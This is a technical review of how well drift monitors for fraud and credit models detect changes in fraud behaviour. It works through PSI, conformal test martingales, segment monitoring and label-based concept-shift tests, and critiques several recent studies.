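- For covariate shift, Solozobov added random noise to the amount and two other features, in growing quantities, and kept the labels.
- For mixed shift, Solozobov added somewhat less noise and also flipped between 3% and 30% of the labels.
- For the label-only change, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate and kept the features.

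The monitors separated covariate and mixed shift from the unaltered data in all five periods. They separated the label-only change in none.

In this experiment, a detection meant that a combined health score fell at least 0.05 below its value for the same period without the alteration. A company could not make this comparison because it has no unaltered copy of its own payments. The combined score also included the age and completeness of the labels, so it fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five periods even when Solozobov altered nothing. The five detections out of five therefore show that the monitors respond to noise in the features, but not that an operator would have known what the response meant.

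The label-only change also seems to have damaged the model in an unusual way. Solozobov measured its performance by F1, which combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r):

| Period | Fraud rate, original labels | Fraud rate after relabelling | F1, original labels | F1 after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.178 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.152 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.142 | 0.008 |

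F1 falls almost exactly in proportion to the fraud rate, as one would expect if the relabelled frauds were chosen at random. The model would still flag the same share of the remaining frauds, so recall would hold steady, but precision would fall because there would be fewer frauds to find. When precision is far below recall, F1 is close to twice the precision, so it falls at the same rate. Solozobov describes this case as a simulation of fraudsters evading detection, but successful evasion would lower recall, so the case looks more like a month in which most fraud has stopped.

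*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) repeated the exercise on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 by the American lender Lending Club. The label was whether the borrower defaulted. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans scored all later loans, and four monitors tracked PSI for the features, PSI for the scores, the entropy and the distribution of confidence.

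Flipping 3% to 25% of the labels changed none of the metrics in any of the ten years. The mixed scenario combined label flips with the same noise as the covariate scenario, and the two gave identical results on every metric. In 2013, for example, the score PSI was 1.029 for both the original data and the label-only change, and 1.211 for both scenarios with noise.

Solozobov left the features unchanged and flipped only labels, which the monitors do not use, so the results had to be zero unless the code contained an error. Solozobov acknowledges this by calling the Lending Club result a structural verification. The preprint also presents the agreement between fraud and credit data as a consistent pattern across both domains, but any data set would give the same result. Neither experiment shows how often P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

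The Lending Club results are more informative about false alarms. Borrowers and lending standards changed greatly over the decade, and the feature PSI was above 0.5, twice its alarm threshold, in every year from 2009. From 2012 onwards, all four monitors exceeded their thresholds on unaltered data, so the added noise could not affect the combined alarm. It affected the alarm only in 2011. In 2013 the noise reduced the average entropy from 0.765 to 0.736, so by that measure the model looked more certain on the noisy data.

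A company that used these thresholds would have had an alarm every year and couldn't have told harmless changes from harmful ones. This is partly because Solozobov kept the 2008 model and reference data for the whole period, which the preprint describes as a stress test. But the problem also occurs in other data sets. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues, who ran KS tests on working supply-chain models and found that every result was highly significant but none mattered in practice.

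### Monitors that reduce each payment to one score

A monitor that uses only the model's score or confidence discards most of the information in the features, so it can also miss changes in P(X). *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) states this limit in general form for conformal test martingales, which are monitors that test for change by placing bets.

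Such a monitor uses a fixed function to score each new example, which may include a label. It ranks the new score among all the scores so far and expresses the rank as a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value. If the data have not changed, the p-values are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor starts with imaginary capital and bets that the p-values will depart from this pattern. If nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so growth on that scale is evidence of a change.

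Hallberg Szabadváry proves that, for independent data, the joint distribution of the p-values stays the same whenever the distribution of A does, so no betting strategy can gain from the change. The reasoning is the same as in the proof for feature monitors, with the score A in place of the features X. Under pure concept shift, the distribution of every score computed from features stays the same, so the result applies to every monitor of features.

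The result also covers changes in P(X) that don't change the distribution of scores. Suppose a fraud model assigns a score of 1% both to small payments from new devices and to large payments from known devices. If one group shrinks by 10,000 payments a month and the other grows by the same number, the distribution of scores stays the same, so a monitor of scores would miss a change that a monitor of device or amount would detect.

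Hallberg Szabadváry demonstrates how large such a change can be with images of handwriting. The model was a logistic regression trained to recognise digits, with an accuracy of 92.6%, and A was its confidence. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in a test sequence with a letter chosen at random from the five handwritten letters closest to it in confidence. The new sequence contained no digits, but the monitor's capital behaved as it had for digits. The monitor quickly detected an unmatched sample of letters. The matching required knowledge of A, so the experiment shows what an informed adversary could do, not what is likely to happen by accident.

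The best choice of A depends on the change a company wants to detect. If A is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an example after the change divided by its probability before, Hallberg Szabadváry shows that no part of that particular change is hidden. In practice, nobody knows the later distribution in advance. Under pure concept shift, a monitor of features also gets no information from the ratio P′(x)/P(x), because it equals 1 for every payment.

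The ratio becomes informative once the payments are labeled. In the device example, a fraud on a known device is nine times as likely after the change as before, and a fraud on a new device is one ninth as likely. For legitimate payments, the ratio stays close to 1. Nearly all the evidence of the change is therefore in the few payments that turn out to be fraudulent.

One can also measure how much of a change a monitor misses, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to an example, and it is zero only if they are the same. Hallberg Szabadváry splits it into a detectable part, which affects the distribution of A, and a part that does not. For the pure concept shift in the device example, the divergence is about 0.0035 per payment when the label is included, but the detectable part is zero if A uses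 only the device.

### A large change that a test with labels misses

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructs the opposite of pure concept shift, a case in which P(X) changes enormously and P(Y|X) stays the same. X and Y are both real numbers and follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the expected value of Y for a given x is x/2. The monitor uses the label, and its score A is the true probability density of y given x.

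After 10,000 examples, the means move from (0, 0) to (20, 10). X shifts by 20 standard deviations, and a plot of the data shows two separate clusters. But the expected value of Y given x is still x/2, because 10 + (x − 20)/2 = x/2. The spread of Y given x doesn't change either, so A keeps its distribution and the monitor's capital does not grow. In a comparison run, the means move only to (2, 2). This raises the expected value of Y by 1 for every x, and the capital grows to more than 10²⁵⁵ times its starting value.

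A feature monitor would detect the shift to (20, 10) immediately. That alarm may not be needed, because the old model's predictions remain valid and its prediction intervals are no wider than before. But this depends on the model being exactly right everywhere, including 20 standard deviations from its original data. A real model would have had no training examples there, so an alarm about P(X) would be a useful warning to check it. Hallberg Szabadváry finds that adding to A a measure of distance from the centre of the original data is enough to detect the shift.

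Solozobov's Lending Club preprint cites this example as a case in which P(X) stays fixed and P(Y|X) changes. In the example, however, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed, and the monitor uses labels, so it is not evidence that feature monitors miss a change in P(Y|X) alone.

A monitor that uses labels can also miss a harmful change if its score leaves out the relevant detail. Suppose the company in the device example tracks only the number of confirmed frauds each month, so that A is the label. The total is 2,000 both before and after the pure concept shift, so this monitor misses it. Separate counts for new and known devices would reveal the change.

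## Why a small fraud rate hides changes in fraudulent behaviour

When fraudsters change their methods, P(X) changes too, unless legitimate payments happen to exactly offset the change in fraud. They usually do not, so there is usually a change in P(X) for a feature monitor to detect. The size of that change depends mainly on the fraud rate.

### The limit on how far P(X) can move

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the shares they give to the same set of payments. It can measure how far a distribution has moved over time, and it is never more than 1.

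When fraudsters alter only their own payments, P(X) changes by π(p₁′ − p₁), as noted earlier. Therefore

TV(p, p′) = π TV(p₁, p₁′) ≤ π.

With a fraud rate of 0.2%, fraudsters can move P(X) by at most 0.2 percentage points, even if all of them switch to methods that have nothing in common with the old ones. If the fraud rate changes too, the limit is the larger of the old and new rates.

This limits every monitor described so far. The KS gap for any feature or score cannot exceed 0.2 percentage points. A classifier trained to tell old payments from new ones can be at most 50% + TV/2, or 50.1%, accurate. The average entropy of the scores cannot change by more than 0.002 bits.

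Recall has no such limit, because it depends only on p₁. It can fall by as much as TV(p₁, p₁′), which is 1/π times the movement in P(X), or 500 times at a fraud rate of 0.2%. By the same equation, if only p₁ changes, a fall in recall of r points must move P(X) by at least πr points.

### A harmful change and a harmless one

When 1,600 frauds moved from new devices to known ones in the device example, and legitimate payments stayed where they were, recall fell from 90% to 10%. This evasion changed the share of fraud on new devices by 80 points, so it moved P(X) by only 0.2% of that, or 0.16 points. Its PSI is

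(0.0484 − 0.05) ln(0.0484/0.05) + (0.9516 − 0.95) ln(0.9516/0.95) ≈ 0.00005.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. For credit scoring, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, set the level for a substantial change at 0.25. Both levels are thousands of times higher than the PSI for the evasion. The doubling of new-device payments was harmless and improved recall, but its PSI was 0.037, nearly 700 times that of the harmful evasion.

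PSI is especially insensitive to rare fraud because it depends on the square of the fraud rate. When each share changes by only a small fraction of itself, ln(p′/p) is close to (p′ − p)/p, so

PSI ≈ Σ (p′ − p)²/p = π² Σ (p₁′ − p₁)²/p.

Halving the fraud rate cuts the PSI to about a quarter.

Du Pisanie and colleagues also review or propose alternatives. One is an average effect size, which divides the change in each group's share q by √(q(1 − q)) and averages the results, weighted by q. Another is the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. A third is the largest change in any group's share relative to its old share.

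| | Evasion | Doubling of new-device payments | Suggested alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.00005 | 0.037 | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| Average effect size | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Overlap | 99.84% | 95% | none |
| Largest relative change | 3.2% | 100% | the company's choice |
| Recall afterwards | 10% | 95% | |

The average effect size would flag the doubling, which PSI misses at its usual thresholds. But all four measures change more under the doubling than under the evasion, so any threshold low enough to catch the evasion would also flag the doubling.

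### Statistical significance and ordinary variation

A change can be tiny and still be too large to be chance. A two-sample test divides the difference between the two months by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. With n payments in each month and an average new-device share of 4.92%, the result is

z = 0.0016 / √(2 × 0.0492 × 0.9508 / n).

A company handling a million payments a month could establish that the share of new devices had changed, because z is about 5.2 and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 payments a month, z is about 0.5, and the gap is indistinguishable from noise.

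It could do the same with PSI by lowering the threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a proof by Yurdakul and Naranjo that PSI, suitably rescaled, follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. With two groups and a million payments in each month, PSI would then exceed about 0.000008 by chance only 5% of the time, and the evasion produces a PSI seven times that value.

Such a threshold is a problem because P(X) also changes for reasons unrelated to fraud. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender whose clients are 50% men in one sample of 100,000 and 50.5% men in the next. A KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although they expect most practitioners to see no instability in so small a change. Their calculation treats the first sample's shares as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which many analysts would still call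 significant. This half-percentage-point change is three times as large as the one the evasion causes.

Suppose the share of payments from new devices normally varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, because of phone launches, holidays and promotions. The difference between two months then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, more than four times the effect of the evasion. Even if fraudsters did nothing new, the test above would typically give z-values around 20 in either direction.

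If the company included this ordinary variation in the standard error, the false alarms would stop, but z for the evasion would drop from 5.2 to 0.2. More payments would not help, since they reduce only the sampling noise. A good seasonal forecast would help by removing the predictable part of the variation. But for the evasion to reach a z of 3, the unpredictable part would need a standard deviation below 0.04 points, on a share of 5%.

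Real payment data give some idea of ordinary variation, but the best available figures conflict. In the Lending Club preprint, Solozobov writes that the feature PSI for the unaltered IEEE-CIS payments stayed below 0.07 in every period. The earlier preprint gives health scores, calculated as 1 minus feature PSI. For the unaltered data, these scores correspond to PSIs of about 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.23, of which only the first is clearly below 0.07.

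Each of these figures also combines 52 features, and neither the preprints nor the software's description, PyPI's *Governance Drift Toolkit*, states how. An average seems unlikely, because adding noise to just three features raised the figure to between 12.9 and 15.1. For an average over 52 features to reach that level, those three would need PSIs above 200 each. A maximum or a sum is more plausible, and in either case a typical feature may have moved much less than the combined figure suggests.

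The comparison with the device example holds whether the figure is an average, a maximum or a sum, because in each case the mean PSI per feature is at least the reported figure divided by 52. Even in the period with the lowest figure, this minimum is about 0.0009, or 17 times the PSI of the evasion. Some features could still be stable enough for a small change to stand out.

### Where the signal is stronger

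Under the approximate formula for PSI, a change in fraud is easier to detect when the fraud rate is high or when the fraud moves to kinds of payment that are otherwise rare.

If fraud made up 3.5% of payments, as in IEEE-CIS, and each class used devices as in the device example, the same evasion would reduce the share of new devices from 7.8% to 5.0%, which an analyst might well notice. The PSI would be 0.013, over 200 times higher than at a fraud rate of 0.2% but still far below the usual alarm levels. A PSI of 0.2 would require a fraud rate of about 18%.

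Now suppose the fraud rate stays at 0.2%, but the 1,600 frauds move to a particular combination of features, such as a large gift-card purchase at night with a new email address. If legitimate customers make 100 such payments a month, the total rises from 100 to 1,700. This 1,600% increase would stand out from almost any ordinary variation, even though P(X) has again moved by only 0.16 points. The company will notice it only if it counts payments with that combination. If it monitors amount, time and email address separately, each distribution may move by no more than 0.16 points.

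PSI remains a poor choice even here. With the combination in its own bin, it comes to about 0.005. In fact, no change in p₁ alone can take it much above 0.03 in the device example, as long as every bin contains at least one payment in each month. In the most extreme case, all 2,000 frauds leave a bin that then holds a single payment and join another that held a single payment, which gives

PSI = 2 × 0.002 × ln(2,001) ≈ 0.03.

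At this fraud rate, a PSI monitor with a threshold of 0.1 therefore cannot flag any such change in fraudsters' methods unless a bin is empty in one of the months. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that such a bin makes PSI infinite.

The largest relative change is much more sensitive to changes in rare groups, but also to chance. A group with an average of 100 payments a month varies by about 10% through sampling alone, and one with an average of 10 varies by about 32%. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that a monitor of this kind is more likely to flag a feature as unstable when the feature has many small groups.

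Statistical theory supports looking where legitimate payments are rare. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, study when a test can detect a small component hidden in a large sample. They find that this depends on the log-likelihood ratio at a suitable quantile of the distribution without that component. For fraud, detection therefore depends on how strongly the new payments stand out in regions where ordinary payments seldom fall. However, a company has only an approximate, slowly changing picture of ordinary payments, so a theoretical limit that treats their distribution as known will be too optimistic.

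### Monitoring by segment

A company can also monitor its payments in separate segments, some of which can have a higher fraud rate than the payments as a whole. If the number of frauds in a segment stays the same, a change in fraudulent behaviour can shift that segment's P(X) by at most the segment's own fraud rate.

Suppose half the fraud in the device example is in online gift-card purchases, a segment with 10,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Fraudsters use new devices for 900 of these frauds, and honest customers use them for 450 of the other 9,000 payments, so the segment's share of new devices is 13.5%. If fraudsters then switch to known devices for 800 of the frauds, the share falls to 5.5%. The 80-point change in fraudsters' behaviour moves the segment's P(X) by 8 points instead of 0.16, because the fraud rate is 10% instead of 0.2%.

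The two-sample z is about 19, even though the segment has only 1% of the payments. It stays above 5 even if ordinary variation in this segment has a standard deviation of 1 point, twice the figure assumed for all payments. But PSI is 0.08, so a company using the usual PSI thresholds would still get no alarm.

Monitoring by segment depends on choosing the right segments. Past labels show where fraud used to concentrate, but a new method may appear elsewhere, so a company will want to monitor many segments. If it tests 1,000 segments once a month, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it should expect 10 false alarms a month when nothing has changed. If it tests them daily, it should expect about 300 a month.

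The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at or below 1%, each of the 1,000 monthly tests must use a rate of 0.001%, which raises the required z from 2.6 to 4.4. The gift-card segment would still exceed this threshold. But the correction only limits false alarms caused by chance, so a promotion that brings honest customers with new phones into one segment would still raise an alarm.

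Finer segments do not help if fraud is spread evenly across them. With 1,000 equal segments, each would have two frauds a month, and the evasion would reduce the number of new-device payments in each segment from 50 to 48.4 on average. The z for each segment would be about 0.2, and the company would do better to pool all the payments again.

A method called higher criticism can help between these extremes, where a modest number of segments each show a weak signal. It checks whether the tests produce more small p-values than chance would, even if none passes the Bonferroni threshold. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* reports that it outperforms Bonferroni in a range of settings. An alarm would show that something had changed, but the company would still have to find the segments responsible.

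Segments also grow and shrink for ordinary reasons. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) describes a test that detects changes within subpopulations but ignores changes in their sizes. If the subpopulations were payment types, the test could ignore a seasonal rise in gift-card purchases and still detect the fall in new devices among them. But if the subpopulations were new and known devices, the evasion would change only their sizes, so the test would miss it.

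Research on imbalanced data, in which some groups or classes are much smaller than others, has produced other ways to stop large groups from hiding small ones. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a method that finds clusters of different sizes in unlabelled data and trains a separate detector for each. This could help if a fraud campaign affects a small cluster of payments, but it would help less if the fraudulent payments fall in the largest cluster, as in the device example, where 1,600 frauds are among more than 950,000 payments from known devices.

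Other methods need labels. Ordinary detectors favour the majority classes and miss changes in the minority ones, according to *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021). The paper's detector compensates for class sizes, which a fraud team can do only once it knows which payments were fraudulent.

Having labels does not solve the problem, because an overall error rate dilutes a local change just as P(X) does. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors that monitor a model's errors. They generated artificial loan applications and changed the approval rule for a random subgroup, which ranged from 1% of the data to all of it. For each subgroup size, they ran 100 experiments, half of them with no change. All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup covered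 about 10% of the data or more. None was satisfactory for smaller subgroups, where they missed many more changes, although false alarms remained about as common. In one example, the model's accuracy fell to zero for a subgroup covering 2% of the data, while its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

The device example shows the same dilution. Before the evasion, the model makes 48,200 false alarms and misses 200 frauds, for an accuracy of 95.16%. Afterwards, it makes the same number of false alarms but misses 1,800 frauds, and accuracy falls to 95.00%. Even a company with a correct label for every payment would see a drop of 0.16 points, the same as the drop in the share of new devices. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports that monitoring subgroups separately reveals severe local changes that global methods miss, but it leaves detection without labels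 to future work.

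## How often the relationship changes in real data

Mathematically, P(Y|X) can change a great deal while P(X) barely moves, and experimenters can produce such a change by flipping labels. But finding out whether this happens often among real payments requires labels from before and after the suspected change.

### Testing for a change once labels exist

One test extends the classifier that distinguishes old payments from new ones. An analyst trains it twice, first on the features alone and then on the features and the label. If adding the label improves the predictions, P(Y|X) has changed, because otherwise the label would add no information about a payment's date beyond what the features already provide.

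Under pure concept shift in the device example, a classifier that uses only the device is right 50% of the time, and one that also uses the label can reach 50.16%. The gain is small because fraud is rare. If the analyst gave the second classifier the label "legitimate" for every payment, it would in effect use only the device, and its answers could change only for the frauds. Adding the label can therefore raise the best possible accuracy by no more than the share of frauds in the test data.

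Accuracy has a worse problem as a measure, because the best accuracy can stay the same however much recall has fallen. For the evasion described earlier, it is 50.08% with or without the label. If each month contributes the same number of payments, the label improves accuracy only where fraudulent and legitimate payments with the same features have moved in opposite directions. When only the fraudsters change, legitimate payments don't move, so the label doesn't improve accuracy.

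Log loss avoids this. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct month, so it also falls when the classifier becomes more certain of right answers. Adding the label lowers the best possible log loss whenever P(Y|X) has changed for payments that occur in both months. For the evasion, the reduction is only about 0.0007 per payment, but it adds up to about 1,460 over two million payments, and chance alone would rarely produce a total above 5.

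### Splitting a change in performance

A second method asks how much of a fall in performance comes from each factor. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the model's average loss at each x, which is R(x) before the change and R′(x) after it. Comparing R with R′ is possible only for payments that occur in both periods, so they define a shared distribution s that gives most weight to such payments:

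s(x) ∝ p(x) p′(x) / (p(x) + p′(x)).

The change in average loss is then the sum of three parts:

(E_s[R] − E_p[R]) + E_s[R′ − R] + (E_p′[R′] − E_s[R′]).

The first and third parts change the mix of payments and keep the loss at each x fixed, so they measure the effect of P(X). The middle part keeps the mix fixed and measures the effect of P(Y|X). A classifier that tells old data from new supplies the weights for s. The method needs only enough new labels to estimate averages, far fewer than a new model would need. Cai and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts employment. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 61% in Maryland.

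The split also shows why a steady error rate doesn't prove that P(Y|X) is stable. Suppose that, in the month of the evasion, honest customers happen to make 1,600 fewer payments from new devices and 1,600 more from known ones. The model then raises 1,600 fewer false alarms and misses 1,600 more frauds. It makes 48,400 errors in both months, an error rate of 4.84%, while its recall falls from 90% to 10%. The three parts cancel:

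| Part of the change | Effect on the error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| P(X), from the old mix to the shared one | −0.16 |
| P(Y\|X), on the shared mix | +0.31 |
| P(X), from the shared mix to the new one | −0.15 |
| Total | 0 |

The middle part is an average over x, so it can be zero even after a real change. For example, fewer false alarms in one group can offset more missed frauds in another. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), which concerns phishing, also notes that when both factors change, the expected error can rise, fall or stay the same.

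A rising error rate is also ambiguous evidence of a change in P(Y|X). *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that corrupted input data can produce the same signal in a detector that monitors errors. Yet most card-fraud researchers detect a shift only when performance falls, according to *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*.

For fraud, the split can understate the change in P(Y|X). If the 1,600 frauds move to a rare kind of payment that the model doesn't flag, the probability of fraud there could jump without the method attributing much of the damage to P(Y|X). With 100 legitimate cases a month and no earlier fraud, that probability would rise from zero to 94%. But these payments were too rare in the old month to get much weight in s, so the method would attribute only about 11% of the damage, measured by missed frauds, to P(Y|X) and the rest to P(X).

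### A fraud dataset with no detectable concept shift

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines whether explanations of a model's decisions stay accurate when P(X) changes. Ozechi first needed to establish that P(Y|X) had not changed too, and so ran label-based tests on IEEE-CIS, the public payment data that Solozobov also used.

Ozechi sorted the payments by time, used the first 60% (354,324 payments) as the training period and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054. One test compared a classifier given the features with one also given the label, and judged the gain in accuracy against 200 random permutations. Another checked whether the AUC of a random forest trained to detect fraud in the training period fell in later windows. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent payment above a randomly chosen legitimate one. Separate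 KS tests compared the distribution of each of the 376 features with its distribution in the training period.

| Window | Fraud rate | Fall in AUC | Accuracy with features | Accuracy with features and label | Features with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32% | −0.027 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 53.7% |
| 2 | 3.49% | −0.013 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 70.2% |
| 3 | 3.13% | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 61.4% |
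| 4 | 3.75% | −0.009 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 64.9% |

The covariate shift is real. The number of significant KS tests says little by itself, since with samples of this size a gap of roughly 0.6 percentage points is enough for significance. But the largest gap in each window was between 15.7 and 22.5 points. An accuracy of 68% or more also implies that P(X) moved by at least 36 points in total variation, assuming that Ozechi drew equal numbers from both periods. (With unequal numbers, guessing "training period" every time would have been right in 86% of cases.)

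The evidence that P(Y|X) stayed the same is weaker. None of the changes in accuracy or AUC was statistically significant, and Ozechi concludes that the two results "point to the absence of concept drift". But the classifier test uses accuracy, which at these fraud rates could improve by at most about 4 points and would not improve at all if only fraudsters had changed. The AUC test is more informative. In the device example, pure concept shift lowers AUC from about 0.93 to 0.53, so the stable AUC is good evidence that evasion on that scale did not undermine the model's ability to rank payments, but it does not rule out smaller changes.

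AUC also does not depend on the fraud rate. Ozechi describes the fall from 4.32% to 3.13% as a moderate label shift, separate from a change in P(Y|X). But strict label shift would have lowered the odds of fraud by 28% for every kind of payment, which changes P(Y|X) and is therefore concept shift. The rate could also have fallen because customers made fewer payments of the risky kinds, with P(Y|X) unchanged. Comparing the random forest's average predicted probability with the actual fraud rate in each window would have helped to distinguish these explanations, if its probabilities were well calibrated to begin with.

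In the same paper, Ozechi also used isolation forests, which look for unusual payments and learn without fraud labels. Between the first and last windows, the original forest's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its PR-AUC, a summary of precision across levels of recall, fell by 46%, while the fraud rate fell by only 13%. Even the forest trained on the last window scored lower on that window than on the first, so the model's age can't be the whole explanation. Frauds may have come to look more like ordinary payments. Ozechi attributes the decline to a change in P(X), but these results don't rule out either that explanation or a change in P(Y|X).

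### Other tabular data and data streams

Outside fraud, changes in P(Y|X) look common. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to study natural shifts in five tabular datasets. In the results of the paper's first version, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the fall in performance in 87.2% of 169 pairs of source and target data, although the introduction gives the figure as 80%. Liu and colleagues contrast this with machine-learning research, which has concentrated on covariate shift.

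These percentages do not carry over to fraud. None of the datasets concerns fraud, and most of the pairs compare different places. Two places can differ in many ways that the features do not record, and each difference can change P(Y|X). A payment company usually compares the same market at two different times, and in the only comparison over time, P(Y|X) accounted for 13% of the fall. One comparison is too few to draw conclusions from, but it is the closest of them to a fraud team's situation. The method also only analyzes falls in performance, so it leaves out harmless shifts. And even when P(Y|X) accounts for a large share of the fall, P(X) may also have changed a lot, which a feature monitor would have detected.

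In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) ran seven feature-only detectors on 11 real data streams, including electricity, weather and insect recordings but no fraud data. They knew exactly where the changes occurred in only one stream, which contains 52,848 recordings of insects in a trap. The insects' wingbeat frequency depends on the temperature, and the creators of the data arranged the recordings by temperature to produce five abrupt changes.

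Lukats and colleagues scored each detector by the average time between false alarms, divided by the average delay before a correct alarm and multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3, a classifier that tells old data from new, scored highest at 104.6 but missed 60% of the changes. BNDM, which tests each feature separately, came second at 33.7. It missed no changes but raised a false alarm about every 4,900 recordings, or roughly ten false alarms for five real changes. Each detector's score comes from the settings that worked best on this stream, chosen after the fact, whereas an operator would have to choose settings in advance.

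On the other streams, researchers usually retrain a classifier after each alarm and check whether its accuracy improves, instead of scoring detectors directly. This method tends to give higher scores to detectors that raise more alarms, because frequent retraining often helps even when the alarms are badly timed. In the insect stream, the relation between its results and the direct score was inconclusive.

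The benchmark cannot show how often P(Y|X) changes without a change in P(X). Temperature affects the wingbeat measurements, so the five known changes also involved the features. The computer-generated streams that researchers often use have the opposite bias. Pure concept shift is common in them, partly because it is easy to program. Lukats and colleagues found few of these streams suitable for their detectors, because many generators change only the rule that assigns the labels and leave the features alone.

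### Changes observed in payments

Real card payments show how much P(X) varies for ordinary reasons. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* used face-to-face payments from Belgian cards over 92 days, from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, the researchers trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could assign another 10,000 to the right day. They grouped days that were hard to tell apart.

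The four groups of days matched the calendar almost exactly: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays (with public holidays), and weekdays in the school holidays. Shopping habits probably explain the match. Adding each day's group as an input to the fraud model raised average PR-AUC from 0.199 to 0.204, with gains in three of five test weeks. The researchers caution that the gain might disappear with better features.

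The researchers never measured P(Y|X), but their weekly results bear on it. They trained a new model for each test week, always on seven days of payments with a week's gap before the test. Without the calendar feature, PR-AUC still ranged from 0.131 to 0.288. This variation could be due to changing fraud, different fraud rates or chance, and there isn't enough information in the published figures to separate the three.

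*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) uses a longer record of 192 million online card payments, with 145 features, from a major French bank. It analyses 3 million payments from one country and 20 million from another. The researchers conclude that the distribution of legitimate payments changed between 2018 and the end of 2021, as did the distribution of fraudulent payments. They examined the change with a distance based on optimal transport, which measures how far the points of one dataset would have to move to match another.

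This is direct evidence that fraud changes. It also makes concept shift likely, since fraudulent and legitimate payments have little reason to change by matching factors, but a distance between datasets doesn't test whether they did. The French case isn't an example of stable features, because legitimate payments changed too.

The closest observed example of models failing while feature monitoring shows no clear change is in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), which evaluates models that classify Bitcoin transactions in the Elliptic dataset as illicit or legitimate. After time step 42, the illicit share fell from about 14% to under 2%, and the models' F1 fell sharply. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measured the distance between the training features and those of each test step, ranged from 0.20 to 0.31 throughout the test period. It did not jump at step 43, and its correlation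 with F1 was only −0.23.

Covariate shift alone could cause such a fall in the illicit share only if P(X) moved by at least 12 percentage points in total variation. MMD shows no sudden movement, so a change in P(Y|X) is more plausible. The paper attributes the collapse to the lower illicit rate. If illicit transactions otherwise looked the same, the odds that a transaction was illicit fell about eightfold at every x. But F1 falls with the illicit rate even when recall holds steady, so F1 alone cannot show whether the remaining illicit transactions had also become harder to recognise. The paper describes the cause as an outside event, so this isn't a case of criminals learning to imitate ordinary users.

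### What the data can show about fraudsters

A stronger test is difficult with public fraud data. The IEEE-CIS dataset covers only six months, too short a period to distinguish a yearly pattern from a lasting change, and many of its features have masked meanings. An analyst might find that a masked feature's relationship to fraud had changed but be unable to tell which criminal method caused the change.

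Other datasets are simulations. *Decomposing Irregular Time Series into Interpretable Temporal Patterns with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests fraud detection on 4.7 million card transactions that IBM generated in a virtual world. Simulated fraudsters change their methods only if the simulation makes them. *ChequeMark* (2026), also based on synthetic data, acknowledges that such data can't reproduce the behavioural changes and unusual cases of a real institution, and that its evaluation did not put all training frauds before all test frauds. Mixing the periods this way hides changes over time.

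Missing labels can make fraud appear to fall when it has only moved. *ChequeMark* notes that fraud labels may depend on manual reports and later investigations, so some frauds remain unlabelled. If nobody reported the 1,600 frauds that moved to known devices, the company's records would show fraud falling from 2,000 cases to 400. A label-based test would detect a change in P(Y|X), but it would suggest only that new devices had become safer and would miss the rise in fraud on known ones.

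Recent papers on operational fraud detection describe an active adversary but don't measure changes in P(Y|X), the relationship between the features and fraud. *FraudFox* (2026) describes an online retailer's system, which combines several fraud indicators and adjusts to fraudsters who try to avoid detection. It reports lower losses after the system was introduced, which is evidence that the system is useful but doesn't show whether P(Y|X) changed or by how much. *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that its model for detecting stolen accounts kept its lead over other models through four consecutive test months. It also says that fraud distributions shift continuously in production, but the model could have kept its lead in AUC whether P(Y|X) was stable or changed moderately.

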